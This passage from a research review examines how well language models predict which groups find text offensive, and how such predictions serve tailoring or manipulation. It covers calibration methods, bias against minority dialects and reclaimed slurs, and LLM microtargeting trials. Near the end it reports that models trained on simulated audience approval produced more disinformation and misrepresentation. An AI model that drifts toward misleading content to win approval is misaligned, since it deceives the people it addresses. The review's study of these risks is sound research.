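Here H is the average of the human ratings collected from the group, m is the model's average for the same items, and M is the model's average for the items without a revealed human rating. The weight λ sets how much the model contributes. Items that were more likely to be selected for a human rating get less weight in H and m and more weight in M, so sampling some people more heavily does not distort the result.

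Suppose the human ratings average 34%, while the model averages 60% on the same items and 56% on the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 34% + (56% − 60%) = 30%. The model's ratings are far too high, but that error is in both of its averages and cancels. The remaining 4-point difference lowers the estimate because the model rated the human-rated items as slightly more offensive than the rest. If the model's ratings were unrelated to people's, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be close to the human average.

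Most of the improvement may come from the human ratings themselves. Uniform sampling collected about 22 ratings from people aged 50 and over. If each rating counts as a yes or no and the true rate is 32%, an average of 22 ratings would typically be off by about 7 points in this dataset, compared with 5.6 points for the corrected estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues did not report the error from using the 200 human ratings without the model.

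Targeted sampling brought little benefit over uniform sampling on offensiveness. It collected 19% more ratings from people aged 50 and over, which cut the error for that group from 5.6 points to 5.2, but the error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 to 7.3. It also collected fewer ratings from Black annotators (6.8 on average instead of 9.0). On politeness, the error for people aged 50 and over fell more, from 13.6 points to 11.2, and coverage rose from 85% to 95%, but the average error across all ages rose from 6.4 points to 7.1.

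Targeting can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for such differences in three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found none that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest checking the first random batch of ratings before choosing a sampling method. They describe their own method as a way to help the worst-served groups rather than to reduce the average error.

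The 95% coverage applies only to the average of the sample, because the "true" averages came from the same 1,000 ratings. The intervals would have to be wider to cover the average of all Americans over 50, because a few strict or lenient people can shift the average of a small sample.

### Thresholds that depend on the target group

Calibration can also vary with the group a text is about. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech survey about 5,990 comments. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict its rater is:

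log-odds of the more hateful of two adjacent answers = θ − δ − α − τ − β

Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how much hatefulness it takes to get a "yes" to the question, α is the rater's general threshold, and τ is the step between the two answers. The term β is the extra threshold that a model applies to comments about a particular group. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ using human ratings, then estimated the other terms for each model. A model with the same threshold for every target group would have a β of zero for each.

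Across nine models and 14 target groups, 82 of the 126 values of β (one for each model and group) differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce about 6 to 13, depending on the cutoff. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, meaning that they judged those comments more hateful than expected, and most also had a lower threshold for comments about Jewish people. The models generally had a higher threshold for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower threshold.

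With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the count shows that the pattern is common but not how large it is. For example, an odds ratio of 1.3 (β = 0.26) would reduce a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer to 43%.

These were the models' own judgements, not predictions of an audience's. If the models show the same tendency when they predict reactions, they will overestimate offence at comments about Muslims for every audience. How well calibrated the predictions are for a group would then depend on which comments were in the test. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found a related problem in a toxicity classifier, which was well calibrated on most comments but much less so on comments that mention identity groups. When trained with two methods meant to make it fairer, the classifier gave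 1.5% to 4.3% of the harmless comments about such groups a toxicity score above 99%. With the standard method, it gave none of them a score that high.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would have a model predict what share of each group will object to each text, then compare the predictions with new ratings from those groups. Every group would have to rate the same texts, or a difference between texts could be mistaken for a difference between groups. The texts should also resemble those the model will be used on, unlike the deliberately provocative ones in most existing collections.

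Testing calibration for a group takes far fewer ratings per text than measuring the group's reaction to one text, because the test averages over all the texts at a given predicted level. Suppose a model predicts that about 30% of a group will find each of 500 texts offensive, and 100 members of the group each rate five of the texts, with no text rated twice. If people's personal rates of objection have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed rate will have a standard error of about 3 points. Testing five predicted levels would take 2,500 ratings per group. Recruiting more people would reduce the error more than asking the same people for more ratings, since a strict rater tends to be strict every time.

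A model could appear calibrated by predicting a group's average rate for every text, so researchers would also need to report squared error. They would also need to compare the model with one that predicts the same baseline for every group. They should then repeat the analysis separately for each group the texts are about, since errors on texts about Muslims and texts about gay people might cancel out in the total.

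Nobody appears to have published a test of whether predictions of offence are calibrated for each group. Amin and colleagues came closest, because their models predicted percentages for women and men on comments with at least 50 ratings from each. They reported bias, variance and squared error, but not whether the predictions at each level matched the observed percentages. They have published the models' answers, so other researchers could check. Dividing the 120 comments into five levels would leave only about 24 in each. If the true percentages within a level had a standard deviation of 15 points, the observed average would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the check could miss calibration errors smaller than about 6 points.

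## How well predictions hold up for minority groups

Predictions of offence are often hardest to check for the groups that abuse targets most. Models have matched Black annotators poorly in POPQUORN and Black adults poorly in Pew's surveys, but a large measured error for a minority group can have four different causes:

- Little text by the group. Models learn how people react from what people write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues, who found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. The filters that developers use to remove low-quality and toxic text also discard a disproportionate share of it.
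- Stereotyped text about the group. A model may have seen a great deal about a group, most of it by outsiders. More text of this kind could make predictions worse.
- Too few raters. The model's estimate may be right and the human average wrong.
- Real variety within the group. Few members may hold the average view, and two small panels of members may give different answers.

Variety alone does not make a group's average harder to predict. Amin and colleagues prove that the error from picturing the wrong mix of people has an upper limit:

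(representation bias)² ≤ V × χ²

V measures how much the communities within a group differ from the group's average, and χ² measures how far the assumed shares of those communities are from the real ones. In the earlier example, half of a group belongs to a community in which 60% object and half to one in which 20% do, but the person guessing gives the first community 80% of the weight. V is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, and χ² is 0.3² ÷ 0.5 + 0.3² ÷ 0.5 = 0.36. The square root of their product, 0.0144, is 0.12, so the limit is 12 points, which equals the error in that example.

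If the assumed shares are correct, χ² is zero and variety adds no error. But χ² divides by each community's real share. If a model gives weight to a kind of person who exists only as a stereotype, that share is zero, so the formula divides by zero and no longer limits the error.

### How many raters a check needs

Suppose 30% of the majority and 35% of a minority group would object to a text. Researchers know only the majority's figure and want to find out whether the minority's differs.

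| Raters from the minority | Approximate 95% margin of error | Chance that the sample puts the minority below 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 points either way | 43% |
| 50 | 13 points either way | 19% |
| 500 | 4 points either way | Less than 1% |

Judging the direction of a five-point difference from five raters is little better than chance. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 350 raters. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 17,500 people to include that many of its members.

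Having people rate more texts helps only up to a point. If people's personal rates of objection have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for the same five people has a standard error of about 9 points, however many texts they rate. With 50 people, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

Most studies of minority groups use small panels of annotators. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) used six annotators, recruited through a call for transgender and non-binary people. Two of them judged each combination of a sentence and a slur.

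### Narrower and rarer groups

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse as a group becomes more specific or less common. They tested this on DICES-350 by asking 16 models what percentage of a group would rate a chatbot's reply as unsafe. Every model's error rose as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women.

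Some of this increase would appear even if the models were perfect, because the human averages become noisier as groups shrink. Suppose 30% of each group would call a reply unsafe, and the three groups have 60, 30 and 10 raters. Sampling noise would add 0.0035 to the squared error for the largest group and six times as much, 0.021, for the smallest.

Noise probably does not explain all of the increase. For GPT-5.1, most of it came from bias, which Amin and colleagues average over all the conversations, so chance errors on single conversations largely cancel. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same people rated every conversation and a few unusually strict women could shift the average for the smallest group.

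In a second sequence, Amin and colleagues narrowed the group from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with no more than a high-school education. This time the error fell in eight of the 16 models, even though the number of raters must have fallen too. The researchers suggest that these young men may be well represented in training text. The number of traits used to describe a group is therefore a poor guide to how hard its ratings are to predict.

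Models also generally did worse for less common races and for older people, and the pattern was clearest in GPT-5.1 and the 120-billion-parameter open-weight GPT model. The result for race is more convincing than the result for age. DICES-350 has about as many Black raters as White raters, so unequal sample sizes cannot explain the gap between those two groups.

Surveys offer larger samples of rare groups. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), the study that found models relying on partisan stereotypes, also concludes that performance deteriorates substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. For this part, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's simulated answers to 30 policy questions with those of 17,673 Americans. The last column shows their "majority" score, which appears to be the share of questions on which the model correctly predicted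 which side the group's majority took.

| Group | Respondents | Average error | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, so party mattered more than rarity. The majority score for Black Republicans, however, fell to the level of chance. If they are closely divided on many policies, a model can easily predict the wrong majority. With 121 respondents, the survey has a margin of error of about 9 points, so some of the actual majorities are uncertain too. GPT-3.5 Turbo described Black Republicans badly, but these figures do not show that its errors grow as groups get rarer.

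The same model's predictions also changed when only the order of the traits in each profile changed. Shor and colleagues found that across 100 random orders, predicted support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question, which is enough to hide a five-point difference between groups.

### Offence that models miss

Studies that asked members of a group directly show whether models predict too little offence or too much. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of which express ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. Four language models from 2024 rated the same comments.

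| Raters | Average toxicity of the ableist comments | Average ableism of the other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.21 |

All four models rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, although Llama's difference was not statistically significant. Three older toxicity classifiers did far worse, with average ratings from 3.34 to 4.03. The language models' lower ratings came from comments with implied prejudice, such as patronising praise. For example, GPT-4 gave 3.8 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart", while disabled people gave it 9.67. The language models' ratings of slurs and threats did not differ significantly from disabled people's.

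Examples like this one probably exaggerate the problem. Each comment received only six or seven ratings from disabled people, and Phutane and colleagues picked out the largest gaps. The averages over 175 comments are much more reliable. Unlike the models, the people read definitions of toxicity and ableism before they rated the comments.

Three of the four models, GPT-4, Claude and Llama, nevertheless came closer to disabled people's average toxicity rating than non-disabled people did. A platform using any of these three instead of a panel of non-disabled moderators would have missed less offence on average. This supports Amin and colleagues' view that models can be better than outsiders at estimating a group's reaction.

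Gemini had the largest average error, but its ranking of the comments was the closest to disabled people's own, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4. Adding 1.75 points to every Gemini score would remove its average error on these comments. GPT-4's weaker ranking would be harder to fix, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order.

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, examined how four models judged language about autistic people. The models recognised terms related to autism but often missed their offensive connotations. They tended to match keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context, the speaker's identity and the possible effect on readers.

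### Offence predicted where members see little

The last column of the table shows the opposite error. Claude and Llama rated the 25 harmless comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. One of these comments explains that a certain word is a slur that harms people with dwarfism. Claude gave it 6.6 for ableism and Llama 6.0, while disabled people gave it 1.33. A platform that relied on those scores might hide a disabled person's objection to a slur.

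Dialect can cause the same error without any slur. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic than speakers of standard American English. The average difference was 0.091, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and all 19 models also rated them as angrier. These ratings describe speakers rather than predict an audience's reaction, but a model that associates a dialect with hostility will probably overestimate how offensive the dialect's own speakers find text written in it.

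The problem is older than today's chatbots. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. It also describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A model trained on their labels could therefore overestimate how offensive Black readers find the former and underestimate how offensive they find the latter, and the two errors might cancel out in an average.

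A developer who tests a model only with phrases such as "a Black reader" could miss racial bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, but reproduced negative judgements when only the dialect implied the speaker's race.

### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within a community

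Some members of a targeted group use a slur among themselves to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators, six to nine for each slur, to judge posts containing the slur used against their own group. (Women are not a minority, but they have reclaimed a slur in a similar way.) The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

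Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the score from Perspective, a toxicity classifier. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective gave every post with that word a score of at least 0.40, so it mainly overestimated how many Black annotators would take offence at another Black person's post. For the f-word, the gap was about 0.3 whether or not the author was assumed to belong to the group the word targets. For the b-word, it was 0.18 for an author from the targeted group and 0.22 for other authors.

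The annotators also disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random. Averaged over all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Two women labelled a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, one taking it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense.

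This disagreement affects how to interpret a later test of newer systems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave the same posts to four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and to four systems built for moderation. They compared each system's label, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority label. Across all three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest value was 0.04.

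Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. However, the annotators who labeled the n-word agreed no better than chance on whether a use was reclaimed (−0.025). If the majority label is close to random, even an excellent model cannot match it. Annotators also agreed with each other most on the b-word and least on the n-word, and the systems' agreement with them followed the same order. The low scores for the n-word may therefore be due as much to the human labels as to the models.

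Some of the results are too extreme for that explanation. WildGuard, a moderation system from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words as harmful. It was designed to screen requests to chatbots, which makes it a poor choice for social media posts. OpenAI's moderation model often gave reclaimed uses high scores for harassment or hate, but it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero for hate.

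The human labels also relied on information that moderation systems usually lack. When deciding whether a use was reclaimed, the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. A system that doesn't know who wrote a post may be unable to reach the same judgement from the words alone.

### Evidence outside the United States

Phutane and colleagues' participants were all native English speakers living in the United States, and the toxicity ratings that Amin and colleagues used also came from Americans. A group that is a minority in the United States can be a majority elsewhere, as Muslims are in Indonesia. A model that has learned about Muslims mainly from American text may not describe Muslims in either country well.

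D3CODE has about 540 annotators per region, enough to measure whether one region is stricter than another overall. But each comment has too few ratings from each region to check whether a model can predict which comments people there find offensive, let alone to test predictions for minorities within the region. The comments are also in English, so the annotators are all people who can read English.

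Even within English, a model can misjudge usage from another country. In British slang, "fag" can mean a cigarette. Perspective's score for a post about smoking 20 of them at once was 0.70 higher than the share of LGBTQIA+ annotators who would report it.

*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) extends the comparison by auditing Western and Indic language models. Survey participants rate comments such as "Life is not worth living if you can't walk" separately for toxicity and ableism, and explain their ratings. Separate ratings are useful for comparing cultures because people in two countries might agree that a remark is prejudiced but disagree about whether it is hostile.

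### Better models or asking the people concerned

More capable models appear to raise fewer false alarms. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their main models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). But the more capable models also generally had a higher threshold for comments about Black people, so greater capability could mean fewer false alarms but more missed offence.

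Targeted data might fill gaps that a larger model would not. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a collection of queer slang checked by community members. Its test set has 790 examples covering 316 terms, with half the examples labelled harmful and half harmless. Annotators agreed moderately to highly about which examples were harmful, so a community that disagrees about reclaimed slurs may still agree about the rest of its slang.

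Adding such text to the first stage of training may not be enough, because later stages can work against it. Developers often tune chatbots with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for texts in White mainstream English. This might contribute to the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black annotators in tuned models, though nobody has tested the connection.

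Explaining a community's norms in the prompt takes less effort but is less reliable. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, four systems improved and two got worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved most. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it raised fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss real abuse.

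Another approach is to infer who wrote the text. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate whether a tweet's author is LGBTQ+ from the tweet and the author's biography, then used what the model had learned to detect reclaimed slurs. This supplies some of the missing context, but it requires a platform to guess people's sexuality or gender identity, and it would work worst for people who keep theirs private.

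The alternative to prediction is to ask the people concerned. Phutane and colleagues call for disabled people to take an active part in developing these systems, partly because the models' explanations lacked their knowledge. For example, when a comment claimed that blind people cannot have light-sensitive migraines, Claude's explanation was a general statement about misunderstanding disability. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some vision, which a more accurate percentage would not have shown.

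The argument from legitimacy, which Amin and colleagues accept for high-stakes decisions, applies even if models are accurate. Even if a platform knew exactly how many disabled people object to a comment, disabled people would still have had no chance to question the platform's rule or propose a different one. They also couldn't hold anyone to account for a rule based on answers they never gave.

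Critics of this argument can reply that a small panel has a weak claim to speak for a community. Chance and colleagues recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and deliberately did not seek a representative sample. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* adds that nobody has settled how many members, or what proportion of them, must call a use harmful before it counts as harmful. Taking part is also a burden. Chance and colleagues' annotators had to read 100 posts containing slurs, and 61% of those who signed up did not finish.

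Combining a model's estimate with ratings from a panel of group members can reduce the error but does not settle the dispute. Suppose the model's estimate for a group is typically off by 10 points, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's. If 35% of the group would object, a panel of five is typically off by 21 points. The most accurate weighted average gives the panel 18% of the weight and is off by about 9 points. With 50 raters, the panel gets 69% of the weight and the error falls to about 6 points.

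These weights are correct only if the model's typical error for that group is known, and measuring that error requires ratings from the group. The calculation also gives the group's members less influence as the model becomes more accurate. That is an advantage to someone who only wants the best estimate, but people who think the group has a right to be heard would see it as the reason not to let an estimate replace the group's part in the decision.

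## Whether predicting reactions serves tailoring or manipulation

Members of a group have to agree to take part in a panel, but anyone can ask a model how the group will react without the group knowing. They can use the prediction to tailor a message, which means changing it so that the audience understands it or isn't needlessly hurt by it. They can also use it to manipulate people, which means influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

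Suppose a bus company is replacing paper tickets with an app, and its draft announcement calls the app "so simple that even your grandmother can use it". A model predicts that 5% of riders under 30 and 40% of those over 70 would find this offensive. The company would be tailoring the announcement if it cut the joke and added a phone number for help. An opponent of the company could use the same prediction to send the joke only to riders over 70, with a caption claiming that the company despises them. That would be manipulation, because the opponent chose the joke to anger them and misrepresented what the company meant.

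Anger alone doesn't make a message manipulative. A passengers' group that truthfully told older riders about the end of paper tickets might make them just as angry, but it would give them a reason they could weigh. It would be harder to classify a case where the company kept the joke in advertisements for young riders and removed it from those for older ones, because this would hide the joke from the people it mocks without misleading anyone.

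One rough test is whether the sender could admit why it chose the wording. The company could easily tell riders it dropped the joke because many older people disliked it, while its opponent could hardly admit it picked the joke to enrage them. But an admission may do little to protect the audience. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report three studies of pop-up warnings on political ads tailored to people's personalities. The tailored ads kept an advantage despite the warnings.

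### How organisations use predicted reactions

Moderators can use predictions to decide whose standards a platform applies. In jury learning, for example, they choose the makeup of a jury whose reactions a model predicts. This can protect a group that the majority overlooks. A government could also use it to remove criticism by choosing a jury of its supporters, who would find much of that criticism offensive.

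Writers can use predictions to test drafts. Political campaigns do something similar with synthetic focus groups, in which models play voters discussing a policy or slogan. A human focus group typically has six to ten people and lasts up to two hours, and a party usually needs several groups for each kind of voter it wants to understand. A simulation takes hours instead of the weeks needed to organise these groups.

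Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fake Plastic Voters* that whether a simulation is justified depends first on what the party wants to learn. They say a party that wants to see how voters form and defend opinions in conversation always needs real people, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, a simulation may be acceptable, depending on how much damage a wrong answer could do.

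| What depends on the result | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | A rough shortlist of messages | Invented personas, or personas based on voter data |
| Choices the party can reverse | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on voter data, ideally corrected with quick human feedback |
| High-stakes choices | Paid advertising, targeting | Simulations corrected with human feedback to decide what to test, then tests on real people |

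In one hypothetical example, a party compares three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters respond best to the first, but real focus groups respond best to the second. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on the second message, revises the message and shows the new version to real voters before paying for advertisements.

Suppressing minority views is a particular problem when a party tests for offence, because an objection that one real voter in ten would raise might never come up in a simulated group. Plausible results can also mislead people inside the party. Novelli and colleagues warn that a faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its position.

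These rules mainly address the risk that a simulation is wrong. A party with accurate predictions could still use them to harm people, so Novelli and colleagues rule out three uses regardless of accuracy: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, finding messages that discourage a group from voting, and refining disinformation. The first ban, for example, would be hard to enforce because a party might simulate its opponent's supporters either to attack their candidate or to avoid insulting them, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the simulation alone. Novelli and colleagues concede that stating the bans doesn't enforce them, but think naming the prohibited uses makes it easier to hold parties to account.

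Predictions can also affect public debate when nobody intends to manipulate it. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries about politicians who rely on AI for their picture of public opinion and then repeat it to the public. If a model wrongly predicted that a group resented a phrase, politicians who repeated the claim could create real conflict over it.

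### Whether knowing the audience makes a message more persuasive

Tailoring and targeted manipulation are both based on the assumption that a message works better when its author knows the audience. Researchers have tested this by comparing tailored messages with generic ones, but they measured persuasion, not offence.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) is an early test in which GPT-4 wrote thousands of messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own traits, some read one tailored to the wrong traits, and others read a generic one. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between tailored and generic messages was not statistically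 significant (p = 0.226). Giving GPT-4 more traits, up to nine, made no significant difference either.

The results on support for NATO show why the choice of comparison matters. The generic message moved opinion by 8.37 points, correctly tailored messages by 5.62, and wrongly tailored messages by 0.96. Correct tailoring did no better than the generic message, and it outperformed wrong tailoring only because the wrong profile made the message much worse. Comparing only the two tailored versions would therefore have made tailoring look effective.

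In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit. They had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes, either with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

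That figure combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the second effect, which the original article reported as significant. Salvi and colleagues corrected this in September 2026 (*Author Correction*). The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Each of these two conditions had only 150 participants, too few to tell whether the information had no benefit or a very large one.

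*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, three experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. In some conditions, the researchers gave the models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In others, they also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant to train the models or select their replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

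| Trial | Information about the person | Tailored compared with generic | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine traits | −1.4 points | Roughly −3.6 to +0.8 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six traits | 49% higher odds | 3% lower to 128% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine traits | +0.43 points | +0.22 to +0.64 |

The first interval is an estimate from the reported p-value. All three results are compatible with a small benefit, but only the largest trial could detect one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

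Studies that used psychological traits had more favourable results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT could shift attitudes and intentions with messages tailored to traits such as personality and moral values. These traits may predict which argument appeals to a person better than age or gender does. Studies also measure different outcomes, and one that asks whether a message seems persuasive may find a benefit that a study of behaviour doesn't. For example, in the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

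*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse than both in each study. This suggests that a sender who is unsure about an audience should use a generic message.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons for their result. The same argument may work best for everyone, GPT-4 may be wrong about what groups believe, or it may reduce a varied group to a single typical member. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) illustrates the third problem with messages about energy that a model wrote for different audiences. The model wrote to a woman over 65 about her children and grandchildren, and to a woman aged 18 to 24 about boosting her career. The study selected these messages as extremes, but they show how a model can change the stereotype without improving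 the argument.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they do not consider personalisation ineffective and expect other experiments to find benefits. The larger trial found a small benefit, even though it included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

It also found stronger methods that require no knowledge of the audience. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, an increase about five times the gain from personalisation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A sender can therefore mislead people quite effectively without predicting how any particular group will react.

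### Predicting which message works for which group

A campaign could also write several messages itself and ask a model which would work best on each group. Models predict the average effects of messages well. In 2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people but consistently overestimated the size of effects.

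Predictions of how effects differ between groups were much worse. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found only low correlations for differences by traits such as gender and ethnicity. A campaign needs to know these differences to send each group a different message.

Noise in the human data may explain part of the weakness. To measure how a message's effect differs between men and women, researchers subtract the effect in one half of the sample from the effect in the other, which gives a standard error twice that of the effect in the full sample. If the real differences between groups had a standard deviation of 2 points and the experiments measured each difference with a standard error of 4, even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the measured differences. GPT-4 may therefore predict group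 differences better than the low correlations suggest, but those correlations still give a campaign little reason to rely on it.

Accurate survey simulations do not show that a model can predict how a message will change people's views. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues this from experiments on climate attitudes. A model may accurately predict how many older people support a climate policy but not whether a message about future generations would change their minds.

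### Why group differences limit the gain

Even perfect predictions would have limited value if groups differ only slightly. When a writer chooses between two drafts, a group's general sensitivity doesn't matter, because it raises objections to both. What matters is whether the group prefers a different draft from everyone else. Suppose two groups of equal size would object to two drafts at these rates:

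| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 23% | 22% |
| Group 2 | 17% | 28% |
| Everyone | 20% | 25% |

Sending draft A to everyone offends 20%. Sending each group the draft that offends it less offends 22% of one group and 17% of the other, or 19.5% overall. A writer who knows the average reaction will choose A over B, which reduces offence by 5 points. Knowing how each group reacts reduces it by only another half point.

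Tailoring has the most to offer when the drafts are equally offensive overall. If the differences between the drafts follow a bell curve across groups, the average gain from sending each group the draft that the model predicts it will prefer is about:

gain = 0.4 × r × s

Here each group has a difference in objection rates between the two drafts, s is the standard deviation of that difference across groups, and r is the correlation between predicted and real differences. If s is 5 points, perfect predictions (r = 1) would reduce offence by 2 points. With an r of 0.34, the best model's correlation for differences between women's and men's reactions to comments, the reduction would be about 0.7 points. Two drafts of one message share most of their content, so s may be smaller than the group differences over unrelated comments would suggest.

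This limit is much looser for individuals because they differ from one another far more than groups do. If s were 20 points across individuals, the same correlation would give a gain of 2.7 points. A few dozen of a person's past ratings also predict their reactions to new texts better than demographic traits do.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information about individual participants and found a gain of less than one point, but a larger gain is still possible. The models had participants' opinions about an issue, but not the records platforms hold of which messages have moved or upset a person before. Participants also exchanged an average of seven turns with the model, so even a model with no prior information could respond to their objections. The trial therefore measured what personal information adds to that conversation, not the full value of adapting to a person.

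### Training a model on its audience's approval

A sender who can collect reactions doesn't need to predict them in advance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message most personas chose and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

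With the second method, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
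| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

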